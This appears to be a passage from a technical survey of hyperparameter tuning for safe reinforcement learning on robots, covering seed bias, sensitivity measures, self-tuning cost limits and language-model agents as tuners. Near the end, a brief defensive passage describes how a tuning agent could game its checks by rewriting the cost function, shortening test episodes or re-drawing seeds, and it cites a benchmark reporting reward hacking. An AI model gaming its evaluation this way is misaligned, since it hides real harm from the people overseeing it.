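Averaging five seeds per combination still leaves a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 averages falls below 25. Training the winner again with ten fresh seeds is much more effective because those seeds played no part in choosing it. A combination with a true cost of 28 then has less than a 1% chance of passing.

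Choosing by return can make the bias worse. Return and cost usually rise together, so the passing run with the highest return often used settings whose true cost is over the limit, and passed because of a lucky seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general statistical problem that the maximum of a noisy quantity is hard to estimate. It also points out that cross-validation, the standard remedy when learning from a fixed dataset, has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement learning.

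Eimer and colleagues measured the size of this effect for return. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link pendulum, once by drawing settings at random and once with an automated method called DEHB. They then retrained with the chosen settings on ten fresh seeds. The score is roughly the number of steps the agent needs, so lower is better.

| Seeds used to tune | Random search: tuning seeds | Random search: fresh seeds | DEHB: tuning seeds | DEHB: fresh seeds |
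|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

With up to five tuning seeds, DEHB scored better than random search on those seeds, but its settings did much worse on new ones. Adding tuning seeds helped random search up to a point but did not help DEHB on this task. Scores also varied widely between repeated searches, so the gap between the columns matters more than the exact figures.

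Harm can vary even more than return. Daneshmand and colleagues trained one competing method twice on the running robot with the same settings, using ten seeds each time. The average was 1,298 falls in one set of runs and 2,852 in the other. A researcher who saw that difference between two settings might well have attributed it to the settings.

### A search procedure

This procedure uses random search and spends most of its runs on combinations that have already shown some promise.

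1. **Fix the limit before the search.** For the arena, judge every run against 25 and train to 23 to leave a margin. Keep the limit out of the search, or the search will loosen it to gain return.
2. **Screen many combinations with few seeds.** Draw 40 random combinations and run each with two seeds. Discard those with an average cost above 25, and keep the five with the highest return. If seeds vary by 4 units, a combination with a true cost of 23 has about a 24% chance of failing this test. Losing some good candidates is acceptable with 40 to choose from.
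3. **Choose with new seeds.** Run each of the five with five more seeds, and take the highest return among those whose average cost meets the limit. Use only the new runs for this decision, because the screening favoured lucky ones.
4. **Confirm on fresh seeds.** Run the winner with ten seeds that played no part in the search, and report those results alone. If the average cost is over 25, go to the runner-up and report the failed attempt as well. Drawing new seeds for the same settings until they pass would bring back the selection bias.

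The procedure takes 80 + 25 + 10 = 115 runs, less than a tenth of the full grid.

Shortening the screening runs would save more compute. Eimer and colleagues found that good settings tend to learn quickly and that bad ones decline soon after training begins, so a short run can often rank settings by return. But a short run is a poor guide to cost, because the Lagrange multiplier λ may still be rising or oscillating when the run stops. Runs used to check whether a setting meets the cost limit should last until λ has settled.

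Ten confirming runs on a physical robot may do too much harm. Researchers can instead do those runs in the simulator, then do a single run on the robot. That run tests whether the simulator was realistic, but it provides little information about variation between seeds.

### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

Two algorithms can reach the same score after very different amounts of tuning. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by comparing settings tuned separately for each task with one combination used on all tasks. The calculation has five steps:

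1. Train the algorithm on every task with every combination of settings and many seeds, and record the average return over the whole of training.
2. Rescale the results on each task so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1.
3. Take the best score on each task and average these scores.
4. Find the single combination with the highest average score across tasks.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3. The difference is the sensitivity.

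For example, suppose that three combinations have these rescaled scores on two tasks:

| Combination | Hazard arena | Block pushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Tuning for each task gives an average performance of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, and the best common choice, B, gives 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is the performance that depends on tuning each task separately.

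A second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, counts how many settings need their own value on each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. If A, B and C differ only in the learning rate, the count is one. An algorithm with one setting to tune for each task is much easier to use than one with ten.

Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants that normalise its inputs, value targets or advantages. They tried five values for each of four settings and trained all 625 combinations with 200 seeds on five simulated robots, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. None of the variants both raised performance and lowered sensitivity, though some had a reputation for making PPO easier to tune. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both performance and sensitivity. In two of them, sensitivity rose more than performance, so much of the improvement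 depended on tuning the settings for each task.

The measures do not include cost, and adding a cost limit can change their values. In the example, suppose that B breaks the limit on block pushing while A and C meet it on both tasks. The best safe common setting then scores 0.60, and the sensitivity rises from 0.20 to 0.35. If no combination meets the limit on every task, the algorithm has no safe common setting, and a paper should report that instead of a number.

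Safety studies should also treat failed runs differently. Adkins and colleagues dropped combinations that diverged in more than 10% of runs, and averaged the others over the runs that did not diverge. That is reasonable for comparing typical returns, but a diverged run may be the one that drives a robot into a wall, so a study of harm should keep it in the average.

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, ask a similar question about offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data to reach whatever goal it is given. Building on earlier work by Mohan and colleagues, they instead measure the share of tested settings that reach at least 90% of the method's best success rate. They tested four methods with 64 combinations of learning rate and temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours recorded actions that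 the critic rates highly. They ran each combination with five seeds.

| Method | Medium ant maze | Moving a cube | Scene with several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 66% | 8% | 3% |
| QRL | 59% | 2% | 8% |
| GCIVL | 3% | 56% | 41% |
| GCIQL | 3% | 28% | 47% |

The share of settings near the best determines how many tries a random search needs. With a share of 59%, four random tries have a better than 95% chance of including a good setting, while with 3%, it takes about 100 tries to reach 95%. The methods that were easy to tune in the maze were hard to tune on the other two tasks, so an algorithm's sensitivity to its settings depends on the task.

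The measure needs to be reported with the success rate, because it compares each method only with its own best result. On the scene task, a quarter of CRL's settings came within 80% of its best, but its best success rate was only 19%. Töpperwien and colleagues also divided training into four phases and mapped the good settings in each. For GCIQL in the maze, the range of good settings was narrow and shifted during training, so settings chosen from short runs may be wrong for long ones.

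### Two comparisons between methods

A new method can look better than older ones just because its designers tuned it more. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and the same fresh test seeds, and retuning a baseline if nobody recorded how its settings were chosen. Two safety papers that publish their tuning in unusual detail show how hard this advice is to follow.

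Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) present D-ATACOM in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method learns to forecast future violations and uses a known model of the robot to make each proposed action safer. They compared it with four constrained baselines on three tasks: moving a cart while balancing a pole, steering round another robot, and air hockey. They tried the same three learning rates for every method, with ten seeds for the search and 25 for the final results. The appendix lists all the values they tried and the ones they chose, which is more than most papers report. Using more seeds for the final results is also good practice, as long as those seeds weren't used in the search.

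The protocol still has three weaknesses. Günster and colleagues selected the settings with the "best tradeoff between performance and safety", a criterion too vague for someone else to reliably make the same choice. They also tuned the cost budget, and only for some methods. On the cart, they considered budgets of 0.1, 5, 25 and 40 for the three SAC-based methods, including D-ATACOM, but only 5 for the two PPO-based methods. D-ATACOM ended up with 40 and all the baselines with 5. In a separate test with budgets of 0.1 and 5, D-ATACOM only balanced the pole where it started. Readers can still compare results because the paper plots the violations each method caused, but the methods were not solving the same constrained problem.

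The third weakness is searching too few combinations of settings. To save computing, Günster and colleagues used one learning rate for the policy, the critics and, in the SAC-based baselines, the multiplier. The search therefore never tested these baselines with the slower multiplier updates that the theory calls for. Some of the baselines' poor results may come from this limited search.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO and four safety baselines. Two of these, Recovery RL and Safe Legged, are published methods that they rebuilt on PPO to use the same recovery controller. For each, they tried three values of one setting, which was the size of the safe region in Recovery RL and the penalty for needing a rescue in Safe Legged. They used ten seeds for nearly every combination of value and robot.

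Even this small sweep changed the baselines' results considerably. On the running robot, doubling the safe region raised Recovery RL's reward from 1,500 to 3,544. Safe Legged, with the largest penalty, reached 4,427, nominally more than SafeExplorer's 3,855, but it fell 738 times per run, compared with 15 for SafeExplorer. Every value that the paper labels as a baseline's best lies at an end of the range tested, so a better one might lie outside it. On the Go1, a better value would have had to raise the reward substantially, because SafeExplorer averaged 5,509 and none of the 59 tuned baseline runs matched the reward of even its worst seed.

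The other two baselines, CPO and PPO with a multiplier, had no sweep. They used OmniSafe's defaults with a few changes, and a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. CPO finished at 0.96 falls per episode on the Go1, 19 times the limit. Daneshmand and colleagues say such failures happen because these methods penalise a fall only after it has happened, not because of poor tuning. That may be right, but an experiment with one configuration can't show it. Each update used 2,048 steps, about two full-length episodes. Unless the code also averages over earlier batches, that is very little evidence for judging whether a policy meets a limit of one fall in twenty episodes, and a larger batch would have been an obvious thing to try.

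Daneshmand and colleagues tuned SafeExplorer itself more extensively. They tested several weights for its imitation term and four schedules for enlarging the safe region, and they set the region's final size for each robot based on how often the recovery controller intervened. They disclose all of this, and none of it is improper. SafeExplorer's large lead over the two tuned baselines on the Go1 is convincing, but the comparison with CPO and PPO with a multiplier shows only that it beats near-default versions of those methods.

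### Reports of low and high sensitivity

Papers often claim that a new method is insensitive to its settings. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) makes this claim for FOCOPS, the algorithm without a clip that Tomilin and colleagues compared with PPO. In FOCOPS, ν is the weight on cost, and λ is a temperature that controls how strongly each update favours actions with a high advantage. Values of λ other than the best, 1.5, lowered performance by 7.4% on average. Removing the ceiling on ν lowered performance by only 0.3% compared with the best ceiling, 2.

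Other experiments found much larger effects.

| Setting | Range | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS, temperature λ | Values other than 1.5 | Six robots with a speed limit | Performance 7.4% lower on average |
| FOCOPS, ceiling on ν | No ceiling instead of 2 | Six robots with a speed limit | Performance 0.3% lower on average |
| SafeExplorer, imitation weight | 0.001 to 1 | Running robot | Reward between 4,770 and 5,886; falls four times as high at 0.01 as at 0.001 |
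| D-ATACOM, cost budget | 0.1 to 40 | Cart and pole | No progress towards the goal at 0.1 or 5 |
| PPO with a multiplier, learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Pushing a block | Return five times as high at 0.001, with cost unchanged |

The low figures for FOCOPS are averages over tasks. An average loss of 7.4% over six robots could mean a small loss on each, or a loss of 44% on one and none on the others. The average also depends on which values of λ were tested, since values close to 1.5 would cause little loss. The main text lists the values tried for the ceiling but not for λ.

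Zhang and colleagues' analysis covered the temperature and the ceiling on ν, but not the step size used to update ν. This step size plays the same role as the multiplier's learning rate in PPO, which strongly affected results in several of the experiments described earlier. All six tasks had a speed limit, and none involved steering around hazards. The result supports leaving the ceiling off on tasks like these, but gives little reason to skip tuning FOCOPS for the arena.

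A setting's effect can show up in one metric and not another. Across a thousandfold range of SafeExplorer's imitation weight, the worst value earned a reward within 20% of the best, but a tenfold change was enough to quadruple the robot's falls during training. With PPO on the pushing task, by contrast, only return changed. A safety paper that calls a setting insensitive should report results for both reward and safety.

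A method that adjusts a setting automatically can still be sensitive to other settings chosen by hand. Günster and colleagues conclude that D-ATACOM needs no excessive tuning, because it adjusts its most important threshold automatically. But that adjustment depends on the cost budget, so the sensitivity moved from the threshold to the budget. In their own test, D-ATACOM was more sensitive to the budget than WCSAC, a SAC-based baseline with a multiplier.

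### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the search, judge whether it was fair and see what resources it took. The entries on the right describe an imaginary study of the arena that used the procedure above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Range of each setting, and the source of any default | Policy learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale; network sizes from SafePO, not tuned |
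| Runs spent on each method, including baselines | 115 for the new method and 115 for each baseline |
| Selection rule | Highest average return among combinations with an average cost of at most 25 over five seeds |
| Seeds | 1 to 7 for the search, 101 to 110 for the results |
| Failed runs | Two runs diverged; both count in the averages |
| Several cost limits | 15, 25 and 40, with a separate search for each |
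| Return and cost for values near the chosen ones | Both outcomes at half and at twice the chosen learning rate |
| Harm during tuning | About 29 million steps inside hazards per search, all in a simulator |

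## Letting an algorithm choose the settings

At 23 core-hours per run, a 115-run search takes about 2,600 core-hours and covers only one task at one cost limit. A new robot, a new sensor or a stricter limit may require another search. Researchers have therefore tried to automate more of this work. Some methods adjust settings while the agent trains, others search from outside the training process, and recent ones use a language model to choose the settings.

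### The case for less tuning

In the master's thesis *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Honari (2024) argues that tuning is one of the main obstacles to using safe reinforcement learning on real machines. Someone has to train the agent, look at the result, change a value and train again, and each attempt can take millions of steps. An algorithm that tuned itself within a single run would make deployment take much less time and computation.

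A tuning algorithm has settings of its own, as PID control does. But the number of settings matters less than how many need a new value on each new task. Adkins and colleagues' count would measure this if it included the tuner's own settings.

Fewer trials should also mean less harm, but some of the harm avoided may only move into the remaining run, because an algorithm that adjusts its settings during training will try some bad ones. It can also exploit a flawed cost signal. Suppose the arena's hazard sensor misses robots that cross a hazard at full speed. An algorithm that compares settings by measured cost will come to favour those that produce fast robots. A person could make the same mistake, but someone watching the robot might notice. A partial remedy is to check the algorithm's choices against a measurement it never used, such as one from an overhead camera.

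Automation could also make comparisons between algorithms fairer. Günster et al. and Daneshmand et al. both tuned their own methods more than some of the baselines. An automatic search can give every method the same number of runs and the same selection rule. A person still chooses the ranges to search, and a range centred on the new method's best value favours that method. But researchers can publish the ranges, and a critic can repeat the search with different ones, which isn't possible with an expert's intuition.

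If only one engineer can get an algorithm to stay within its cost limit, a company that depends on the algorithm is in trouble when that engineer leaves. It makes sense to automate the settings that affect only how well the agent learns, such as the learning rate, and to let people choose the ones that define what it is allowed to do. The cost limit, for example, sets how much harm is acceptable, and if an algorithm picks it, the people who ought to make that decision may not realize it was made.

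### Tuning the multiplier's learning rate during training

A meta-gradient tunes a setting in much the same way that ordinary gradients train a network. The algorithm makes an update, scores the result on other data, and calculates how the score would have changed if the setting had been slightly different. Suppose the arena robot is 10 over its cost limit, λ is 1 and λ's learning rate η is 0.01. Plain ascent raises λ to 1.1. The chain rule gives

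change in score per unit of η = (change in score per unit of λ) × 10,

because each extra unit of η would have raised λ by the excess cost, 10. If a higher λ improves the score, the algorithm raises η, and if not, it lowers η.

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses meta-gradients to tune the learning rate of λ, the weight on cost, in an off-policy algorithm. The method, MetaL, uses one critic to predict reward minus λ times cost and scores each update by that critic's prediction error on a held-out part of the batch. Calian and colleagues also tried scoring updates by the policy's loss, which gave the worst results.

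Prediction error is a strange score for a safety method because it doesn't measure harm. When cost is over the limit and the critic learns slowly, the method's formula raises λ's learning rate if outcomes are better than the critic predicted and lowers it if they are worse. The score also covers only one update. λ can take dozens of updates to overshoot and come back, so a rate that looks good after one update may still cause swings.

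The tests of MetaL used eight seeds on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. In some versions of these tasks, no agent could both do the task and stay within the limit. The main score was the return, which could reach 1,000, minus 1,000 times the amount by which the agent exceeded the limit.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Combined score |
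|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
| Learned λ with a constant learning rate | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| λ fixed at 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |

MetaL had the best combined score, and a fixed λ of 0.1 was close behind. Fixed values of 10 and 100 did far worse. Calian and colleagues gave overshoot a weight of 1,000 in this score. With a weight of 4,000, a fixed λ of 1 would have beaten MetaL.

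The two ways of learning λ differed most when the limit was impossible to meet. With a constant learning rate, the agent sacrificed its return trying to comply. MetaL's learning rate for λ fell almost to zero, so λ stopped changing and the agent earned what return it could while still breaking the limit. Calian and colleagues see this as an advantage because they are considering limits that people often set wrongly and violations that are undesirable but not catastrophic. That is reasonable for a limit on energy use. On a robot that works near people, the software would in effect drop the limit without any warning. It should at least raise an alarm when λ stops changing while cost is still too high.

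### Learning the cost limit as well

Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, use meta-gradients to adjust both the cost limit d and the entropy coefficient α. In their tasks, any violation ends the episode. The cost critic predicts the discounted probability of a violation, and d limits the average of that prediction over states from the replay buffer. Each round of training has five steps:

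1. Train the reward and cost critics. The cost critics also learn from a separate buffer of violations.
2. Raise λ if the average predicted cost is above d, and lower it if the average is below.
3. Update the policy, using the new λ, to increase predicted reward plus the entropy bonus minus λ times predicted cost.
4. Score the new policy on a fresh batch of states by λ times predicted cost minus predicted reward, and move d in the direction that raises this score.
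5. Take the new policy's most likely actions in the starting states, and move α in the direction that raises predicted reward minus λ times the excess over d.

The first three steps are close to ordinary SAC with a multiplier. The score for d rises as the policy gets worse, which seems backwards, but Honari and colleagues explain that the limit should reflect the policy's worst case.

Honari derives the resulting change in d in the thesis. Apart from a positive constant, it is

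−g_C · (g_R − λ g_C),

where g_R and g_C are the gradients of predicted reward and predicted cost with respect to the policy's weights. Suppose the policy had a single weight, and raising it by 1 added 5 to the reward and 1 to the cost. With λ at 2, the expression is −1 × (5 − 2) = −3, so the limit tightens. With λ at 10, it is −1 × (5 − 10) = 5, so the limit loosens. Honari interprets the rule as always pushing the policy towards safety, but the second case shows that it can do the opposite.

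The rule for α replaces SAC's usual entropy target. It raises α if the push towards randomness in the last policy update also increased the policy's expected reward from the starting states, minus the penalty for cost. Unlike the usual target, this ties exploration to safety. But the cost critic uses a discount of 0.6 and the reward critic uses 0.99, so the rule accounts for long-term reward but almost no harm beyond the first few steps.

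### Five simulated tasks and a mug of coffee

Honari and colleagues compared Meta SAC-Lag with several baselines, including SAC with a multiplier and a fixed limit. They tuned that baseline's limit and starting λ for each task. The violation rate is the share of recent episodes that ended in a violation.

| Task | Tuned SAC: return | Tuned SAC: violation rate | Meta SAC-Lag: return | Meta SAC-Lag: violation rate |
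|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 956 | 0.42 | 813 | 0.49 |
| Mobile robot closing a drawer | 2.2 | 0.69 | 63.1 | 0.20 |
| Car circling between two walls | 11.7 | 0.10 | 13.8 | 0.31 |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | −6.6 | 0.66 | 7.5 | 0.004 |
| Hand turning an egg | 128.7 | 0.21 | 115.4 | 0.11 |

Meta SAC-Lag did better on both return and violations with the drawer and the box, and worse on both with the humanoid. With the car, its return was slightly higher, but it hit the walls three times as often. With the egg, its return was somewhat lower, but it had half as many violations. The paper's table doesn't include the variation between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

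Learning the limit probably contributed little to the box result. Another baseline, which adjusts α by meta-gradient but keeps the limit fixed, had a return of 7.6 and a violation rate of 0.007 on that task. The tuned SAC baseline failed in two thirds of episodes there, which suggests the tuning hadn't gone well.

Honari and colleagues also trained Meta SAC-Lag on a real robot arm that had to carry a mug of coffee to another cup and pour it in. Collisions and spills counted as violations. The reward for reaching the cup depended only on distance, with no extra penalty for jerky movement. In simulation, adding such penalties to the reward raised the success rate, while counting spills as violations produced smoother movements. The real arm did about as well as the versions trained in simulation, despite sensor noise and physical wear. This is good evidence that the method can run on hardware,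 but not that self-tuning helped, because they didn't train any other algorithm on the arm.

Several choices remained manual:

- **Starting λ.** It was 10 for the humanoid and the drawer, 100 for the car and the egg, and 1,000 for the box. These values came from the tuned baseline.
- **Discounts.** The cost discount was 0.6 and the reward discount 0.99 on every task.
- **Learning rates.** Both networks and λ still had their own, and so did d and α.
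- **Starting values of d and α.** Both were 1, and α could not go higher.
- **The scores used to adjust d and α.** An alternative score for d gave worse results on four of the five tasks.

Early in training, the penalty comes entirely from the starting value of λ. The predicted cost is a probability, so while the limit d is 1, the cost can't exceed it unless the critic is wrong, and the first updates can only lower λ. Somebody found that starting value through the kind of trials that the method was supposed to avoid.

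### Whether a learned limit is still a limit

A cost limit is normally set independently of the policy, but Meta SAC-Lag adjusts its limit in response to the policy. The limit's final value depends on when each part of the algorithm stops changing. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the policy stops changing when g_R = λ g_C, which corresponds to the frontier condition dR/dC = λ. The bracket in the formula for the limit d is then zero, so d stops changing too. The multiplier λ stops changing when predicted cost equals d.

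Any point on the frontier can satisfy all three conditions. If the arena robot were trained this way, it could converge to a cost of 10 with a large λ or a cost of 60 with a small one. The outcome would depend on the starting λ and the learning rates. The final limit would therefore reflect how training went, and a policy that met it might not be safe by anyone's standards.

The units make the limit even harder to interpret. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and ends in a violation. With a discount of 0.6, an accurate critic would predict a high cost only in the last few steps, and its predictions would average about 0.02 over the episode. An agent could therefore fail in every such episode and still be far below the tuned baselines' limits, which were between 0.4 and 0.6.

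A learned limit could still be useful under a ceiling that people set. If d_max is the most harm they will accept, the algorithm can use

d ← min(d_max, d + proposed change).

If people set a ceiling, d_max, on the safety limit d, the algorithm could choose a stricter limit when doing so barely reduces reward, or use one temporarily as part of a training curriculum, but it could never permit more harm than people had agreed to. Engineers would check the finished policy against d_max, using the actual costs recorded in new episodes. Honari and colleagues started d at 1, the highest possible probability, so their experiments had no such ceiling.

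The thesis also describes a method that does without a limit and charges a fixed penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty has to exceed

(r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min bound the reward for a step, γ is the discount, and H is the greatest number of steps between the point where failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if H is 10, and 1.73 if H is 100. An engineer may be able to estimate H from a robot's braking distance, which is much easier than guessing a good penalty. An adaptive version tunes a second safety setting by meta-gradient, but a person still has to choose an "aggressiveness" parameter.

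### Searching from outside under a constraint

Bayesian optimisation runs whole trials and uses the results to fit a statistical model, which predicts the return and cost of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. A safe version tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction of its cost is under the limit. Suppose the arena's limit is 25 and the pessimistic prediction is the mean plus two standard deviations. Setting A has a predicted cost of 18 with a standard deviation of 2, and setting B has a predicted cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 6. The search may try A, whose pessimistic cost is 22, but not B, whose pessimistic cost is 27. Results from A may then reduce the uncertainty about B enough for the search to try it.

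This method comes from robotics. Wendl and colleagues, for example, cite a 2016 paper on safe Bayesian tuning of robot parameters. Someone has to supply at least one setting known to be safe and decide how quickly cost can change between neighbouring settings. That rate is difficult to choose here because cost can jump after a tiny change in λ, and a model based on smooth changes would underestimate that risk.

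When engineers tune the gains of a fixed controller, a trial can be one short flight or drive. In reinforcement learning, a trial is a full training run, which can do a great deal of harm before it ends with a safe policy. If training takes place on hardware, the pessimistic prediction therefore has to cover the total harm during training as well as the final cost.

Population-based search trains many agents at once. At regular intervals, the worst agents copy the networks and settings of the best, then change the copied settings slightly. Settings can therefore change during a run, which suits cases like Töpperwien and colleagues' maze, where the best values shifted during training.

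A constraint makes it hard to decide which agents are best. Ranking them by return alone spreads the settings of the agents that do the most harm. *SB-TRPO* reports safe reward, a measure that could help, which sets the return of any episode with a violation to zero. The equivalent for the arena would be to count an episode's return only if its cost is at most 25, which is stricter than limiting the average cost. A robot that earns 30 in every episode but exceeds the limit in half of them would score 15.

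λ can be slow to rise, so the interval between rankings should also be long enough for it to settle, which leaves few rankings in a short run. An earlier ranking by return would favour agents whose λ rises slowest, since they haven't yet given up any return for safety, and one by cost would favour agents whose λ rises too fast and later swings. A population of 20 takes about 460 core-hours at the rate used above, and all 20 agents have accidents while they learn, which is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify with physical robots.

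### Adjusting the penalty after training

In-context reinforcement learning lets an agent adapt to a new task after training, without changing its weights. The agent is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and it first learns from recorded histories of agents working on many related tasks. On a new task, it receives its own recent history as input, and its behaviour changes as that history grows.

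Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, add a multiplier to such a network. A small extra output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and their method, A-Lag, multiplies the action's probability by

exp(−λ × predicted cost)

before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 0.5, a λ of 3 cuts the probability of the costlier one from 50% to 18%. After each episode, A-Lag changes λ by

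η × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget used in training,

and keeps it between zero and a ceiling, λ_max. For example, if η is 30, the budget is 20, the largest budget is 50 and the episode cost 35, λ rises by 9. No one has to choose λ for the new task. But λ always starts at zero, so the first episode has no correction.

Kwon and colleagues tested A-Lag on five simulated tasks with three seeds, against the same kind of network without a multiplier. A-Lag had a lower average cost on all five tasks and a lower return on four. The largest drop in return, about 18%, was on a task with a four-legged robot and a hidden speed limit. A-Lag did not both break the budget less often and get a higher return on any task, so it mostly traded return for safety.

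Average cost didn't always reflect how often A-Lag broke the budget. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than the version without the multiplier and its cost predictor, but it went over budget in 15.8% of episodes instead of 12.3%. On the four-legged robot, it roughly halved the share of episodes over budget, from 35.6% to 18.4%, but went over by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was about the same. A tuner that used only average cost would miss both differences.

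Kwon and colleagues chose λ_max, the ceiling on λ, with an ordinary sweep. On the training tasks, they tried eight fixed values of λ from 0.3 to 1,000 and took the largest one up to which the return stayed above 75% of its value without a penalty. The 75% threshold is a judgement about how much performance to give up for safety. The sweep gave ceilings of 1, 10 or 30, depending on the task. On average λ peaked below half of its ceiling, but the ceiling also determined how fast λ moved, because they set η equal to λ_max.

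The training histories also involved manual choices, because they came from a teacher with hand-written rules for each kind of task. In the navigation tasks, for example, the teacher's route planner added a penalty of 0.3 for entering an area near a known hazard while at least half the budget remained, and 1,000 once less than half remained. A-Lag saves work if people use the network on many new tasks. For a single task, building the teacher would probably take longer than tuning λ.

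### AI agents as tuners

Unlike any of these methods, a language model can read the code, look at the training curves and suggest a kind of change that nobody listed in advance. Wei, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Agent²*, built a system that does this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old. In the first stage, the language model rewrites the task's observations, actions and reward. In the second, it chooses the learning algorithm, the networks and settings such as the learning rate. After each training run, the system gives the model a summary of the results, prompts it for improvements and keeps the version with the highest score. On the simulated walking robots, each stage allowed up to five rounds.

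The comparison was mostly with the default settings of one software library. On the four-legged Ant robot, Agent² raised PPO's return from 2,811 to 3,832. On a humanoid, it raised the return of an algorithm called TD3 from 548 to 5,426, but the default settings were plainly poor, since another library's defaults reached 5,190. That other library's defaults also beat Agent² with SAC on the Ant, 5,850 to 4,372. Agent² is therefore good at improving on poor defaults, but it doesn't always match well-chosen ones.

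Rewriting the task helped in 83% of cases, and choosing the algorithm and settings helped further in 67%. The gains from this second stage were moderate, at 13% for PPO on the Ant and 18% for SAC on a driving task. None of the benchmarks had a cost limit. The system prompts the language model to list a task's constraints, but it selects versions by score alone.

Using such a system on the hazard arena would require stricter rules, because the language model could reduce measured cost by rewriting the cost function, shortening the test episodes or trying new seeds until one passed. *AI Agents Automate LLM Post-Training with Rapid Gains but Reward Hacking Risks* describes a benchmark in which agents have ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model. The "reward hacking" in its title refers to this kind of behaviour. The cost function, the limit and the test code should be in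 files that the agent can't change, and people should pick the final test seeds after the agent has finished.

Agents have improved quickly since these systems appeared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

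Monitoring is a large part of tuning. An agent could compare λ's input with the real cost of new episodes after every update of every run, which no person has time to do. Udinmwen (2026) reports, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, that agents handle 79% of such checks well. At that rate, someone would still have to step in on about 24 runs of a 115-run search. The figure doesn't distinguish runs where the agent asked for help from runs where it missed a problem, a difference that matters a great deal in safety work. These estimates also come from OpenAI's own research, so they are only indirect evidence about robots with cost limits. Udinmwen also reports that heavy use costs up to $23,000 a day for some researchers.

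| Method | What it sets | What it leaves to people | What it costs | Where it has been shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaL | λ's learning rate, during training | Cost limit, the other learning rates, the score for each update | Extra gradient calculations at every update | Four simulated tasks with a cost limit |
| Meta SAC-Lag | Cost limit and α, during training | Starting λ, discounts, learning rates | Extra gradient calculations, plus trials to find the starting λ | Five simulated tasks with constraints, with mixed results, and one real arm |
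| Safe Bayesian search | A few numerical settings | Cost limit, ranges, a safe starting point, how fast cost can change | A full training run per trial | Robot parameters; training runs are a harder case |
| Population-based search | Settings that vary during training | Cost limit, ranking rule, population size, interval | A run for every member of the population | Ordinary tasks |
| A-Lag | λ on each new task, after training | Budget, ceiling on λ, the teacher's rules | Recorded histories, training and a sweep | Five simulated tasks with budgets, usually at some loss of return |
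| Agent² | Task definition, algorithm, networks and settings | Choice of task and score; with a constraint, also the cost function and limit | Up to ten training runs on a walking robot, plus use of a language model | Ordinary tasks |
| OpenAI's coding agents | Whatever researchers delegate, including monitoring | Goals, and the tasks that agents can't finish alone | Up to $23,000 a day for some researchers | OpenAI's own research |
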